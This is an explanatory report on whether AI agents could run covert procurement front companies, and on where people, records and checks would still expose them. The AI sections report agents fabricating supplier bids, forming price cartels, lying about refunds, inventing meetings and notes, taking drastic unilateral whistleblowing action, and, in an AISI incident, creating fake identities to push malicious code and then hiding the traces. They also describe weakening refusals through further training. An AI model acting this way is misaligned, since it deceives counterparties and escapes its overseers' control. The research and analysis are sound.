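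People who were deceived and committed no crime can report what they know, but prosecutors cannot offer them a lighter sentence in return. The director in the earlier example gained five years by cooperating, whereas an innocent shipping clerk would gain nothing and might lose a customer or her job. She may not even realise that the booking was unusual. The authorities can ask her for help or order her to hand over records, but they first have to know that she has something relevant. A cooperating defendant, by contrast, has a reason to volunteer the names of people whom investigators have never heard of.

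A reward could give her a reason to come forward, provided that she suspected something and that investigators could collect a fine from somebody. US authorities can impose civil penalties on a company for export violations even if it did not know it was breaking the rules, and they may reduce the penalty if the company reports the violation itself. A deceived machine-tool maker may therefore gain some leniency by coming forward. But it can report only the details of its own sale, such as the customer's name, the emails and the delivery address, and investigators would still have to find out who was behind the purchase.

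## How AI agents fail, refuse and keep records

Replacing people with AI agents helps a network less if the agents make mistakes, turn down the work or leave a written record of it. Since 2025 developers have let AI agents run real and simulated businesses for weeks or months, which gives some idea of how reliable the agents are.

### A shop in an office

The best-documented trial is Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). Anthropic and Andon Labs, which tests AI systems for safety, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. An AI agent nicknamed Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers. In the first phase, it ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model now several generations old. That phase lasted a month, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money by selling below cost*.

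The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that customers talked the agent into discounts, and that it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind. It said it would end discount codes, then began offering them again within days.

Other errors would be more dangerous for a procurement network than a bad price. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It also invented a conversation with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, which had no such employee, and claimed to have signed a contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. If a procurement agent emailed a machine-tool maker about a meeting that never happened, the maker would have good reason to ask questions.

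In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. It gave the agent a customer database and a record of what each item had cost, and required it to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, even though the business had expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the required research among the most effective changes. But the agent still could not pay for anything without a person, and people also had to deliver the goods and resolve problems with customers.

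### A boutique and a café

The trials of 2026 were more ambitious. In April, Andon Labs opened a San Francisco boutique run by an agent called Luna, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). Luna planned the shop, stocked it and hired two people, but scheduled nobody to work on opening day. The company's founders signed the lease and helped with permits.

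The founders had given Luna $100,000. After four months the shop was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Rent of $7,500 a month would account for $30,000 of that if it came out of the same budget, so the lease may have contributed as much to the loss as the agent did. Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close. It also offered to send an employee money through the payment app Venmo, where it had no account.

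Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm in April, run by an agent called Mona that used Google's Gemini. Fortune (2026) describes the company's system as a lead agent with sub-agents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. Mona was good at setting up the business. It arranged electricity and internet, advertised jobs, obtained a permit for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers (Landymore, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, 2026).

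It was much worse at buying. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes a post in which Andon Labs says Mona also ordered 120 eggs, though the café had no stove. An Andon Labs employee suggested that Mona lost track of old orders once they fell outside its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café made fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

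A front company does not need to make a profit, so these losses matter less than they appear to. Mona's early successes are closer to what a procurement network needs, because a front company also has to open accounts and deal with officials. But if an agent forgets it has ordered a vacuum pump and orders three more, the supplier may wonder why a small trading firm needs four.

People also corrected many of the errors. The baristas noticed the eggs, and one of Luna's employees told The New York Times that she had to "boss the boss". A network with very few people would have nobody on site to do this, so the trials may make agents look more reliable than they would be alone. The Anthropic trials may also make agents look less reliable, because employees kept trying to trick Claudius for fun, which a front company's suppliers would rarely do.

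### Better at business, and less honest

Andon Labs also runs a simulation called Vending-Bench, first published in 2025, in which an agent manages a vending machine business. The second version lasts a simulated year and includes hostile suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who want refunds, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. TechFeed, a Japanese technology digest, reports that each agent starts with $500 and sends or receives between 3,000 and 6,000 messages per run.

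In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 set a record with an average final balance of $11,182 over five runs. The newest models can therefore keep a simple business going for a long time, at least in a simulation. But Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could earn about $63,000, more than five times the record.

The agent made some of its money dishonestly. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that the agent fabricated supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. Yet Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as its least deceptive recent model, according to TechFeed. Both could be true, because a model that is honest in most tests may behave differently when its only goal is to increase its bank balance.

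Some of this dishonesty would be useful to a covert network. An agent that invents a rival bid to get a lower price might also defend a cover story under questioning. But a supplier or customer whom the agent has cheated may complain to a bank or the police, so a network that wants to stay hidden would rather pay the refund.

### The same fault in every company

AI agents that run on the same model and have similar instructions tend to go wrong in similar situations, more so than human clerks do. This is because they share the same weights, the numbers set in training that largely determine a model's behaviour. Their mistakes will still sometimes differ, because a model's output is partly random and each agent builds up its own notes.

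In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI agent called Seymour Cash, partly to stop it giving money away. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the manager tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Anthropic says the manager shared many of Claudius's blind spots and notes that both ran on the same underlying model.

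Suppose an agent makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 orders, and a second agent checks its work. If the checker catches 90% of the mistakes, two will remain. But suppose 12 of the 20 come from a blind spot that the checker shares. It will miss all 12, and if it still catches 90% of the other eight, about 13 mistakes will remain. A network could use a different model as the checker, though two models trained on similar material may also share blind spots.

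A fault can also recur in later models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview all formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. Opus 4.8 mostly avoided this behavior, apart from some price-fixing, but performed worse in the simulation. A later model, Claude Fable 5, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* notes the similarity to the earlier models and adds that Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

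If a fault appeared as often in front companies as those cartels did in the simulations, about 30 companies in a network of 40 would show it. The fault would be more useful to investigators if human buyers rarely showed it. Plenty of human buyers bluff about rival quotes, but far fewer email a supplier to thank them for a visit that never happened. If two suppliers each received such an email, the senders might be two companies in the same network.

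Investigators could also give a publicly available model the same task hundreds of times and record which mistakes recur, something they cannot do with a human clerk. They would have to guess which model the network used and roughly what instructions it had, and the developer might replace the model in the meantime. But replacing it could change the behaviour of all 40 companies in the same week, which might itself be a clue. Nobody appears to have tested any of this on real front companies.

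### What agents refuse to do

Developers train most commercial models to refuse certain requests. Even in the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius turned down orders for sensitive items and would not explain how to make harmful substances.

Claudius did worse on commercial law. In the second phase, an engineer proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Claudius and its manager were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law, bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. These agents did not seem to know that they were breaking the law, but Andon Labs writes that Opus 4.8 was well aware of what it was doing when it fixed prices.

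Covert procurement resembles the onion contract more than a request for poison. An agent asked to get three quotations for a machine tool sees an ordinary purchase. Whether it has any reason to refuse depends on how much the network has told it.

An agent that has only the cover story is like an unwitting shipping clerk. It will not refuse, but it may cause trouble by acting as if the story were true. If a seller asks to see the workshop where the machine will cut gearbox housings, the agent may well offer a date for a visit. An agent that knows the true buyer can avoid this mistake, but it also has grounds to refuse, and anyone who later reads its instructions will learn who the buyer is.

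### Agents that contact the authorities

Some models have gone further than refusing. In May 2025 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's behavior in tests before its release. Testers placed the model in scenarios where its users were doing something seriously wrong, gave it access to a computer's command line and told it to take initiative. The model frequently took drastic action, such as locking users out of systems or sending evidence to journalists and law enforcement.

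Those instructions matter, because few companies tell their software to act boldly. A later study by Agrawal and colleagues introduced WhistleBench, a set of staged cases of misconduct. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the benchmark counts an agent as whistleblowing if, for example, it emails an official or a journalist without the user's approval. A message to the organisation's own compliance team also counts. Agrawal and colleagues found that the rate of whistleblowing varied widely between families of models. It was higher when the agent had instructions to act morally, and lower when the task was more complex or the agent had a detailed procedure to follow.

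A procurement agent would probably have a complex task and a detailed procedure, and nobody would urge it to act morally. The rates in such tests may therefore be higher than in a real network. The tests also make the misconduct fairly easy to find, whereas a network could spread the evidence among several agents.

### Should machines report wrongdoing?

Slavkovik and colleagues argue that AI agents should be able to blow the whistle if clear rules govern how they do it. AI systems now process more information than people can monitor, and some of it reveals wrongdoing that no employee would notice. The argument is stronger for an AI-run network, because the agents may have replaced the people who could have become informants.

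Under their proposal, an agent reports first to the organisation's own compliance staff. It can go to an independent auditor or a regulator if the matter is urgent or the first report fails. Someone checks the claim against the evidence before opening an investigation, and the agent's identity stays sealed. This could work in a large manufacturer, but in a front company the first report would go to the people committing the crime.

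Slavkovik and colleagues also limit the proposal to reports about the organisation that makes or deploys the agent. They treat a report about a user as an exception to confidentiality that needs separate justification. Their examples include a smart speaker that overhears people planning a terrorist attack and a smart home that detects a teenager's marijuana and calls the police. A system that reported the attack plan might well report the teenager too, and they favour very strong protection for privacy at home.

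False reports are another serious problem. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. When employees pointed out that it could not wear clothes, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff. This did little harm, but a false report to a customs service could delay an honest company's shipment for weeks.

Even a low error rate would produce many false reports if agents handled enough purchases. Suppose agents make 10 million purchases a year, of which 100 are for covert networks. If they report 80% of the covert purchases and 0.1% of the honest ones, the authorities will receive 80 correct reports and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one report in 100 will be correct. These numbers are invented, but covert purchases are surely a tiny share of all trade. Someone could also feed an agent false evidence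 to get a competitor into trouble.

A mistaken refusal does less harm, because an honest buyer can explain the purchase or place the order without the agent. The company that supplies the model can have staff review suspicious conversations and decide which ones to pass on. This would filter out many false alarms, but the company would have to read some of its customers' messages.

A network that controls its own model is unlikely to be hindered by agents that refuse tasks or report them. Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone can run a copy and train it further. Further training can make a model refuse less, and some models refuse less than others to begin with. A network that runs the software also decides whether its agents can message outsiders. Investigators therefore cannot count on agents to replace informants, particularly against a state with its own engineers.

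### What an agent writes down

A human buyer can keep a plan in their head, but an AI agent that works for weeks has to store it somewhere. Anthropic gave Claudius tools for keeping notes because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Agents that work together also have to send each other messages, as Claudius and its manager did, sometimes all night.

Investigators could learn much more from these notes and messages than from the documents a network shows to sellers. An end-user statement contains the cover story, while an agent's instructions may also include its purpose. A network could delete the notes, but its agents would then be more likely to repeat orders or contradict something they wrote a month earlier.

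An agent's notes can also be wrong. After the blazer episode, Claudius's notes described a meeting in which Anthropic's security staff had supposedly told it that the episode was an April Fool's joke. No such meeting took place. Investigators would need an independent record, such as a bank's visitor log, to rely on an agent's note about a meeting, just as they would with a cooperating defendant's statement.

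### Records held by AI companies

Where these records end up depends on where the model runs.

| Where the model runs | Who may hold the prompts and replies | Who knows the customer |
|---|---|---|
| On the AI company's service | The AI company and the network | The AI company |
| On a rented cloud server | Mainly the network, on the host's machines | The cloud host |
| On the network's own computers | The network | Perhaps only the firm that sold the computers |

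The AI company's files are an independent record, and AI companies have used their files to expose misuse. Anthropic made its allegation about a Russian procurement manager in a September 2026 report. Google published a similar report in January 2025, and Arnold cites it on North Korea's IT workers.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent to try to break into about 30 organisations. It estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers had given the agent a cover story, telling it that it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic still recognised the campaign from activity on its own service and closed the accounts. It also found that the agent sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

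The selection problem applies to these reports too, because they omit whatever the companies missed. The companies also choose what to publish and rarely release the underlying conversations, so outsiders have to take much of the evidence on trust. Investigators may need a court order to get the conversations, and the company may already have deleted them under its normal policy.

A conversation is also less useful if the account belongs to a nominee or an invented person. Arnold recommends that governments require companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers are, much as banks do. He also wants standards for identifying AI agents that connect to financial systems. Such checks could help investigators trace an agent's messages to someone who pays for it, although the person named on the account might be the director of another front company.

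If a network runs a model on its own computers, no AI company can see the prompts, notice a suspicious pattern or close the account. Investigators lose a possible source of tips and a set of files that the network cannot delete. The network may have to accept a weaker model. TechFeed reported that in a competitive round of Vending-Bench in July 2026, Kimi K3, a model with published weights, finished with about $3,200, compared with about $7,400 for the leading model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One round is weak evidence, and a network may not need the best model to order a vacuum pump.

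Sellers and banks would still have records of the emails and payments that reached them. The agents' own notes would exist only on the network's machines. To read them, investigators would have to find the building, seize the machines before anyone wiped them, and get past any encryption.

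## Where an AI-run network would still need people

A network can keep its agents' notes on its own computers, but it still has to open bank accounts, satisfy sellers and take delivery of heavy equipment. These steps need a person because the law requires one, because a bank or seller insists on one, or because someone has to unload the equipment.

### Eight steps in one purchase

The table shows where a missile workshop's network would still have to use or deal with a person to buy a five-axis machine tool, even if AI agents wrote every letter and filled in every form for its front company. The last column is a rough judgement, because rules differ between countries and some sellers check more than others.

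| Step | Why it takes a person | Must that person be witting? | What they could notice | How firm the requirement is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company registration | The registry expects a named founder and director | No | They are director of a company they know nothing about | Firm where someone checks identities, weak where a form is enough |
| Bank account | The bank has to name a natural person as owner or manager | No | Payments that do not fit the stated business | Fairly firm, though some banks check customers only remotely |
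| End-user statement | Somebody has to sign the promise and answer for it | Not if they believe the cover story | There is no workshop at the address | Firm for many controlled goods, but the signatory may never have to appear |
| Seller's call or visit | A visitor expects premises and someone who knows the business | Not for a call or a tour of real premises, but almost certainly for a fake workshop | Questions they cannot answer, or rooms with no machines | Weak for a call, firm for a visit |
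| Customs brokerage | The exporter or a broker has to answer for the declaration | No | A weight, value or description that looks wrong | Moderate, because software can do much of the filing |
| Receipt and storage | Someone has to unload the crate and sign for it | No | Goods that do not match the label, or that leave again within days | Very firm for heavy goods |
| Installation and repair | A large machine tool needs fitting, adjustment and spare parts | The maker's technician need not be, but the buyer's own staff usually are | Where the machine is and what it makes | Firm for machine tools, weaker for small components |
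| Official inspection | The inspector expects someone to open the door and show the goods | Only if the goods are missing | Missing or substituted goods | Firm once an inspector arrives |

At most of these steps, the network could use someone who believes the cover story. It needs a person who knows the story is false mainly when a check would contradict it. A hired receptionist can let in a visitor from the machine-tool maker, but somebody has to explain why a firm that claims to cut gearbox housings has none on site.

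The network can also avoid some requirements through its choice of country, for example by registering a company where directors do not have to appear in person. But it cannot move the maker's factory, so it has to deal with the maker's staff and the export authorities in the maker's country, wherever its own companies are.

Buyers sometimes want a person on site for their own reasons. Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas chip smuggler, travelled from Houston to North Carolina in November 2024 to inspect a batch before he shipped it, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. His company operated from a vacant office suite with a fake address, so a visitor would have found no business there even if AI agents had written flawless emails on its behalf.

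### Who has to prove their identity

In the United States, individual states register companies, and most do not ask who ultimately owns them. Congress tried to fill this gap in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required many companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so the requirement applied only to foreign companies that register to do business in the country. Under a separate rule, American banks must identify the people who own or manage their corporate customers.

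The United Kingdom has gone in the opposite direction. Since 18 November 2025, new company directors have had to verify their identity, and so have people with significant control, usually those who own more than a quarter of the shares. Existing directors got a year to comply. People can verify their identity online, so the check depends partly on how well software can tell real faces and passports from generated ones.

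European Union member states must let people set up at least private limited companies online, and Estonia can register a company in under two hours. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, warns in ACAMS Today's *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025) that if a company can also open its bank account online, an AI agent could give a false name and address and supply a fabricated passport image. The EU has promised guidelines by 2027 on how financial institutions should check customers remotely.

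Under the international standards, banks are supposed to keep looking until they find a person. According to *Beneficial Ownership of Bank Accounts & Exchange of Information* (Knobel, 2026), a bank first looks for anyone with 25% of the shares. If there is nobody, or the bank has doubts, it looks for anyone who controls the company in another way, and failing that it names a senior manager. This procedure should produce a person's name even for a company that an AI agent runs, but the senior manager may be a nominee who knows no more about the company than the bank does.

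### Who owns a company that AI runs?

Knobel raised this question in an earlier article, the Tax Justice Network's *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025). He sees little new in cases where a person controls the company and uses AI only to invent a director or automate the registration, because nominees and ready-made companies already cause the same problems. He also sees no difficulty with a company that follows fixed instructions, such as buying gold whenever the price falls below a certain level, because whoever gave the instructions still controls the company.

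The difficulty starts when an AI system makes the company's decisions and even the system's developers cannot predict them. A founder who paid for the system but cannot influence it has no control in any ordinary sense, though the law might still treat him as the owner. Knobel also imagines someone asking an AI system to make money and the system deciding by itself to set up companies. That person might neither own nor control them.

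The question would not arise in this form for most AI-run procurement networks. If officials at the missile workshop tell AI agents what to buy, the officials control the front company, even if the agents write all its letters. Investigators might struggle to prove this, but they would need a new definition of ownership only if no person had set the goal.

Knobel's answer is to count anyone who benefits from the company as an owner, as Colombia already does with people entitled to dividends. This could work well for a company that makes money, but a front company may pass the machine on at cost and never pay a dividend. The benefit then goes to whoever receives the machine. That is the end user, and the network already lies when the seller asks who that is. The wider definition might make more people liable once investigators had traced the machine, but it would do less to help them trace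 it. Knobel would also have registries collect details of assets, bank accounts and payments, which would help an investigator more than the definition itself.

Knobel also proposes that every company should have at least one real person behind it. This person might have to live in the country, appear at a police station or a bank, and accept liability. The check would be repeated whenever the company changed hands, and online registration would stop until officials could reliably recognise AI-made video. His main concern is deterrence, since an AI agent does not fear prison.

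A rule like this would make it harder for a network to use invented directors, but a real director who knew nothing might still satisfy it. Estonian crypto firms had to have directors and officers responsible for preventing money laundering. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, an unemployed plumber called Sergey Bezrodny had headed 24 crypto companies. "I was just a front," he said, adding that he did not know which millions had passed through. He was no use as a safeguard, but he was willing to talk, and his name connected the companies.

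### The house in Arizona

American companies often mail laptops to remote workers' homes and expect the laptops to connect from inside the country. North Korea's IT workers could apply for these jobs under other people's names but did not live in the United States, so they used an address provided by Christina Chapman of Litchfield Park, Arizona.

The IRS, the US tax authority, helped investigate Chapman and describes her work in *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025). Chapman received the laptops and kept them at her home, so that employers believed their staff were working in the United States. She sent 49 laptops and other devices abroad, including several shipments to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She also received and forged payroll cheques, had wages paid into her own bank accounts and transferred money overseas. She helped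 the workers get jobs at 309 American companies, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

Some North Korean IT workers have used AI-made personas, but the IRS describes 68 stolen identities in this case and does not mention AI. With AI-made personas, the workers would still have needed somewhere to receive laptops.

In October 2023, agents searched Chapman's house and seized more than 90 laptops. She had attached notes identifying the company and identity that went with each one. The notes must have made it much easier to work out which employers she had deceived, but the IRS does not say what first led investigators to the house. The case is good evidence of how much a search can reveal, but not of how investigators find the right house to search.

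Fortune (2025) reports that Chapman claimed to have helped the North Koreans unwittingly, but she had pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, aggravated identity theft and conspiracy to launder money. A judge sentenced her to 102 months in prison. Her claim and her plea might both be partly true. Someone who forges payroll cheques knows that something is wrong, but she may not know which government the money is for, so she can be a poor witness to the fraud's purpose.

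Other North Korean workers relied on similar help. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes how Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang ran houses full of laptops for a scheme that reached more than 100 companies and used the identities of at least 80 Americans. An FBI official announcing the sentence in the Chapman case said that even North Korea cannot succeed "without the assistance of willing U.S. citizens", though he had reason to stress this. Workers who managed without an American helper might also be less likely to appear in court papers.

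The position of an AI-run network's helpers matters more than their number. One woman in one house served 309 companies, so an AI-run network might need only one warehouse and a few staff for dozens of front companies. But a single search of that warehouse could expose most of those companies.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

Chapman mostly had to keep laptops switched on. In the $2.5 billion server case, prosecutors say, people had to make it look as if thousands of servers were in a warehouse in Southeast Asia when they had already gone to China.

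The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* summarises the indictment, which alleges that a company in Southeast Asia ordered the servers and claimed to be the end user, and that a logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went there in a few weeks in spring 2025. For an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas.

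They allegedly used some of the same dummies again for a visit by the US Commerce Department. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) identifies the visit as a post-shipment verification, in which officials check that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be. Before the officials came, Ting-Wei Sun and another broker allegedly unpacked the dummies, used a hair dryer to loosen the labels and serial number stickers they wanted to move, and put the dummies into the manufacturer's boxes, all of which surveillance cameras recorded.

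Sun pleaded guilty in October to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, The Indian Express reports. The indictment also accuses him of making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during the inspection. His co-defendant Yih-Shyan Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case in March, so the details above remain allegations against Liaw and Chang.

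A broker in a $2.5 billion scheme allegedly moved the stickers himself. He may have thought that hired workers would ask questions or talk, though the indictment may leave out other people who helped. A hired crew would have been a risk. In the alleged New Jersey scheme, an undercover agent watched hired workers change the labels, according to Covering Katy News.

The footage is powerful evidence, but its role in the investigation is unclear because prosecutors have not said who owned the cameras or when investigators obtained the recordings. The cameras may have belonged to the warehouse's landlord, which would make the footage an independent record that the brokers could not erase, or to the company that rented the warehouse, which would mean the network recorded its own activity.

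The case also shows the limits of on-site inspections. The group allegedly reused dummies from the August audit in December, which suggests that the first visit had not exposed them. A visit forces the network to supply convincing objects and people who know about the deception, which is expensive and risky, but a visitor who only compares stickers with a list can still be fooled.

### Signatures for sale

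Some networks need a person mainly for a name to put on company documents. In 2023 Rama Group, a new company in Kyrgyzstan, began sending goods to Russia. On paper, its founder and director was Valeria Baigascina, a 25-year-old part-time model who lived in Belarus, about 2,300 miles from the company's address. BBC News found her name while searching customs documents, then got her telephone number through her social media posts (*UK war tech sent to Russia by Insta model's firm*).

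The documents listed two shipments by Rama of lenses supposedly made by Beck Optronic Solutions, a British company whose products go into tanks and fighter jets. Another company at the same address in Bishkek, the Kyrgyz capital, made four more shipments, and the six together were worth $2.1 million. C4ADS found that Rama completed 1,756 shipments to Russia between July and December 2023, of which 1,355 contained goods on a list of items most useful on the battlefield.

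Baigascina said she sold the company in May 2024 and that "nothing like that was supplied" while she owned it. The friend who bought it also denied breaking any rules. Beck said it had no dealings with Russia or Kyrgyzstan. It believed that it had not made some of the listed goods and that the customs papers might be false. If Beck is right, the customs records are weaker evidence about these lenses, but they would still show that somebody was sending goods to Russia under Rama's name.

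Rama averaged nearly ten shipments a day. One director living 2,300 miles away is unlikely to have arranged them all, so other people probably did most of the work. AI agents could have done much of that work instead, but the network would still have needed the same things from the director.

Olena Tregub, who runs the Ukrainian anti-corruption organisation NAKO, gives a fuller explanation in *The New Face of Russia's Sanctions Evasion*. She says that a Belarusian company called Gruppa13 recruits young people to register shell companies around the world. Her published evidence is that Baigascina tagged many Instagram photographs with Gruppa13's name. That suggests a connection but does not prove that anyone recruited Baigascina or that she knew what Rama was shipping. Tregub's article is also an opinion piece, and it differs significantly from the BBC's report on who shipped lenses to a Russian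 maker of bomb guidance systems. Tregub writes that it was Rama, whereas the BBC attributes those shipments to the other company in Bishkek.

At a conference in Washington, Tregub heard about a woman who tried to buy aircraft equipment from an American company. The company's compliance staff checked her background and found that she worked as a manicurist. The story is second-hand and gives no names, but it illustrates a weakness of real nominees, whose jobs, friends and photographs may not fit the cover story.

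AI can invent a director whose career fits the role perfectly, but an invented director cannot appear at a bank. A network that has to satisfy both an identity check and a curious seller therefore needs a real person with a plausible background. Such people are harder to find than people who want quick money, and they have more to lose if the scheme fails.

### Cheaper substitutes for trusted people

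Networks have often relied on relatives and old colleagues because strangers might talk or steal. AI agents could make strangers easier to use, since the agents can write to thousands of people and give each a small job with a harmless explanation.

Recruiting strangers online as nominees costs little, but most people who receive an offer will probably ignore it. In OCCRP's *‘Make a Molotov Cocktail’*, a report on arson and sabotage, Indrek Kannik, who heads a defence research centre in Estonia, calls Russia's recruitment of saboteurs through social media "trash fishing" because the success rate and the cost are both low. Lending a signature sounds much less dangerous than setting a fire, so the success rate for nominees may be higher.

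Suppose one person in 50 agrees to act as a nominee. A network that needs five nominees has to approach about 250 people, and the 245 who decline may still have the message. AI can make the messages almost free, but unless it also makes them more persuasive, the network will still have to approach just as many people. If even one in a hundred of those who decline tells somebody in authority, investigators will get two or three reports.

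A network can also rent companies that come with directors. *‘There will be no trace’* (Peutherer, 2026) describes a broker called Dima who offered to route payments from Russia through his own companies across Europe. "The directors are not Russian," he wrote. A network that used him would not need to recruit anyone else. But he would know about the arrangement, and he has to advertise to people he cannot see. In this case, the potential customer was an undercover reporter. Dima may also have exaggerated what he could provide.

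AI agents can do some of the hiring themselves. Luna, the agent that ran the San Francisco boutique, took on two employees. ACAMS Today describes an earlier test, publicised in 2023, in which GPT-4 claimed to be blind when hiring someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out software. Knobel expects that an agent could similarly hire a nominee remotely to open a company in person on its behalf.

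Websites where AI agents can hire people for errands would make it simpler for a network to recruit workers. A worker might never speak to anyone, and might not find that odd, because plenty of honest short-term work is already done that way. However, the website would have a record of the job description, the account details and the payment, so an investigator who found one suspicious errand could ask what else the same account had ordered. No publicly known procurement case involves an AI agent hiring the people, so it is hard to say whether such workers would turn up on time, follow odd instructions or keep going after a problem.

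Lawful contractors are probably the best substitute. A network can hire a customs broker, a warehouse and a crane crew, who are competent and won't find the job strange because they do the same work every day. The warehouse staff know when a crate arrived and left, the broker knows its declared value, and neither has any reason to speak to the other.

Contractors, unlike most hired nominees, keep independent records, though those records may look entirely normal. A customs broker may also have a licence to protect, so it may refuse a doubtful job rather than risk the licence for the fee.

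Some tasks are hard to give to a contractor without revealing their purpose. A person who shows inspectors around a fake workshop will realise what is going on. The technicians who install a machine tool in the missile workshop probably will too, although they may be state employees in a country where foreign investigators cannot reach them. If the machine needs a repair by its maker's technician, the buyer has to let an outsider see the building, move the machine to a site that looks legitimate, or do without the technician. Sellers have fewer chances like this to see where servers and small components are used.

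### The maintainer who refused

People outside a network can also refuse to help it. In a rare example from July 2026, someone refused an AI agent that was using false identities, although the case involved software rather than controlled goods.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measured how well seven models could solve a hacking challenge. It ran the test 122 times, gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in ten of the runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

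In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It looked up the project's maintainers, the volunteers or staff who decide which changes to accept, and created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another name. The maintainer rejected the code.

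Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. AISI says the agent did so to complete its task, which was hard and in some runs wrongly described. If a network's organisers gave their agents little more than a shopping list, the agents might also invent referees or customers without asking, and false identities could then be in circulation that the organisers knew nothing about.

The maintainer had two advantages over a machine-tool seller. The first was being able to examine the code itself, so it mattered little how many people seemed to support it. A seller can inspect the order but not the buyer's real purpose, and may have to rely on references and documents. The maintainer also lost no commission by refusing.

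AISI cautions that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant. It also cannot be certain when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. One refusal does not show how often other maintainers, let alone export managers, would refuse.

The agent also left evidence when it failed. The maintainer had seen the code and the messages, and GitHub, the site that hosted the project, could identify the accounts and help remove what the agent had left there. A network that writes to 30 machine-tool makers to find one willing to sell leaves its emails with the other 29. Those firms may delete the emails, but if two firms compare the ones they received, they may find that supposedly unrelated customers made the same request.

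### What unwitting people have to lose

An unwitting helper usually knows only one name, one address or one delivery, but has little reason to hide it. If an official asks a forwarder where a crate went, the easiest thing for the forwarder to do is look it up.

This applies less to nominees. A director who signed false papers without reading them may have believed that everything was legal, but she can still face debts in the company's name or questions about her signature. Bezrodny talked about his role, whereas Baigascina told the BBC that its claims were false and hung up. She may have been telling the truth, and a reporter's call is not an official inquiry. Even so, a nominee has more reason to be guarded than a lorry driver.

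People who help unwittingly can also realise what they are involved in. Suppose a warehouse manager notices that crates labelled as farm equipment are far too heavy. If he reports it that week, he has done nothing wrong. If he accepts an extra fee and lets another 20 crates through, he may have committed a crime and has a reason to keep quiet.

It therefore matters how soon investigators ask. In the first week the manager will probably look up which lorry took the crate and give them its number. Six months later he may want to speak to a lawyer first.

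## Checks that work without a mistake or an informant

A procurement network can hire discreet people and fill in every form correctly, but its cover story is still false. For example, a machine tool it bought is in a missile workshop, and the business that supposedly needed it may not exist. Investigators can look directly for discrepancies between the story and the facts by checking the business, the money or the goods.

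### Does the business exist?

A licensing officer who doubts the front company that says it wants a five-axis machine to cut gearbox housings could ask customs what the company has imported, the electricity supplier how much power it uses and the tax office how many people it employs. A real machine shop buys metal, runs heavy equipment most weekdays and pays machinists, so a company with two employees that uses only as much electricity as a small flat is not cutting gearbox housings.

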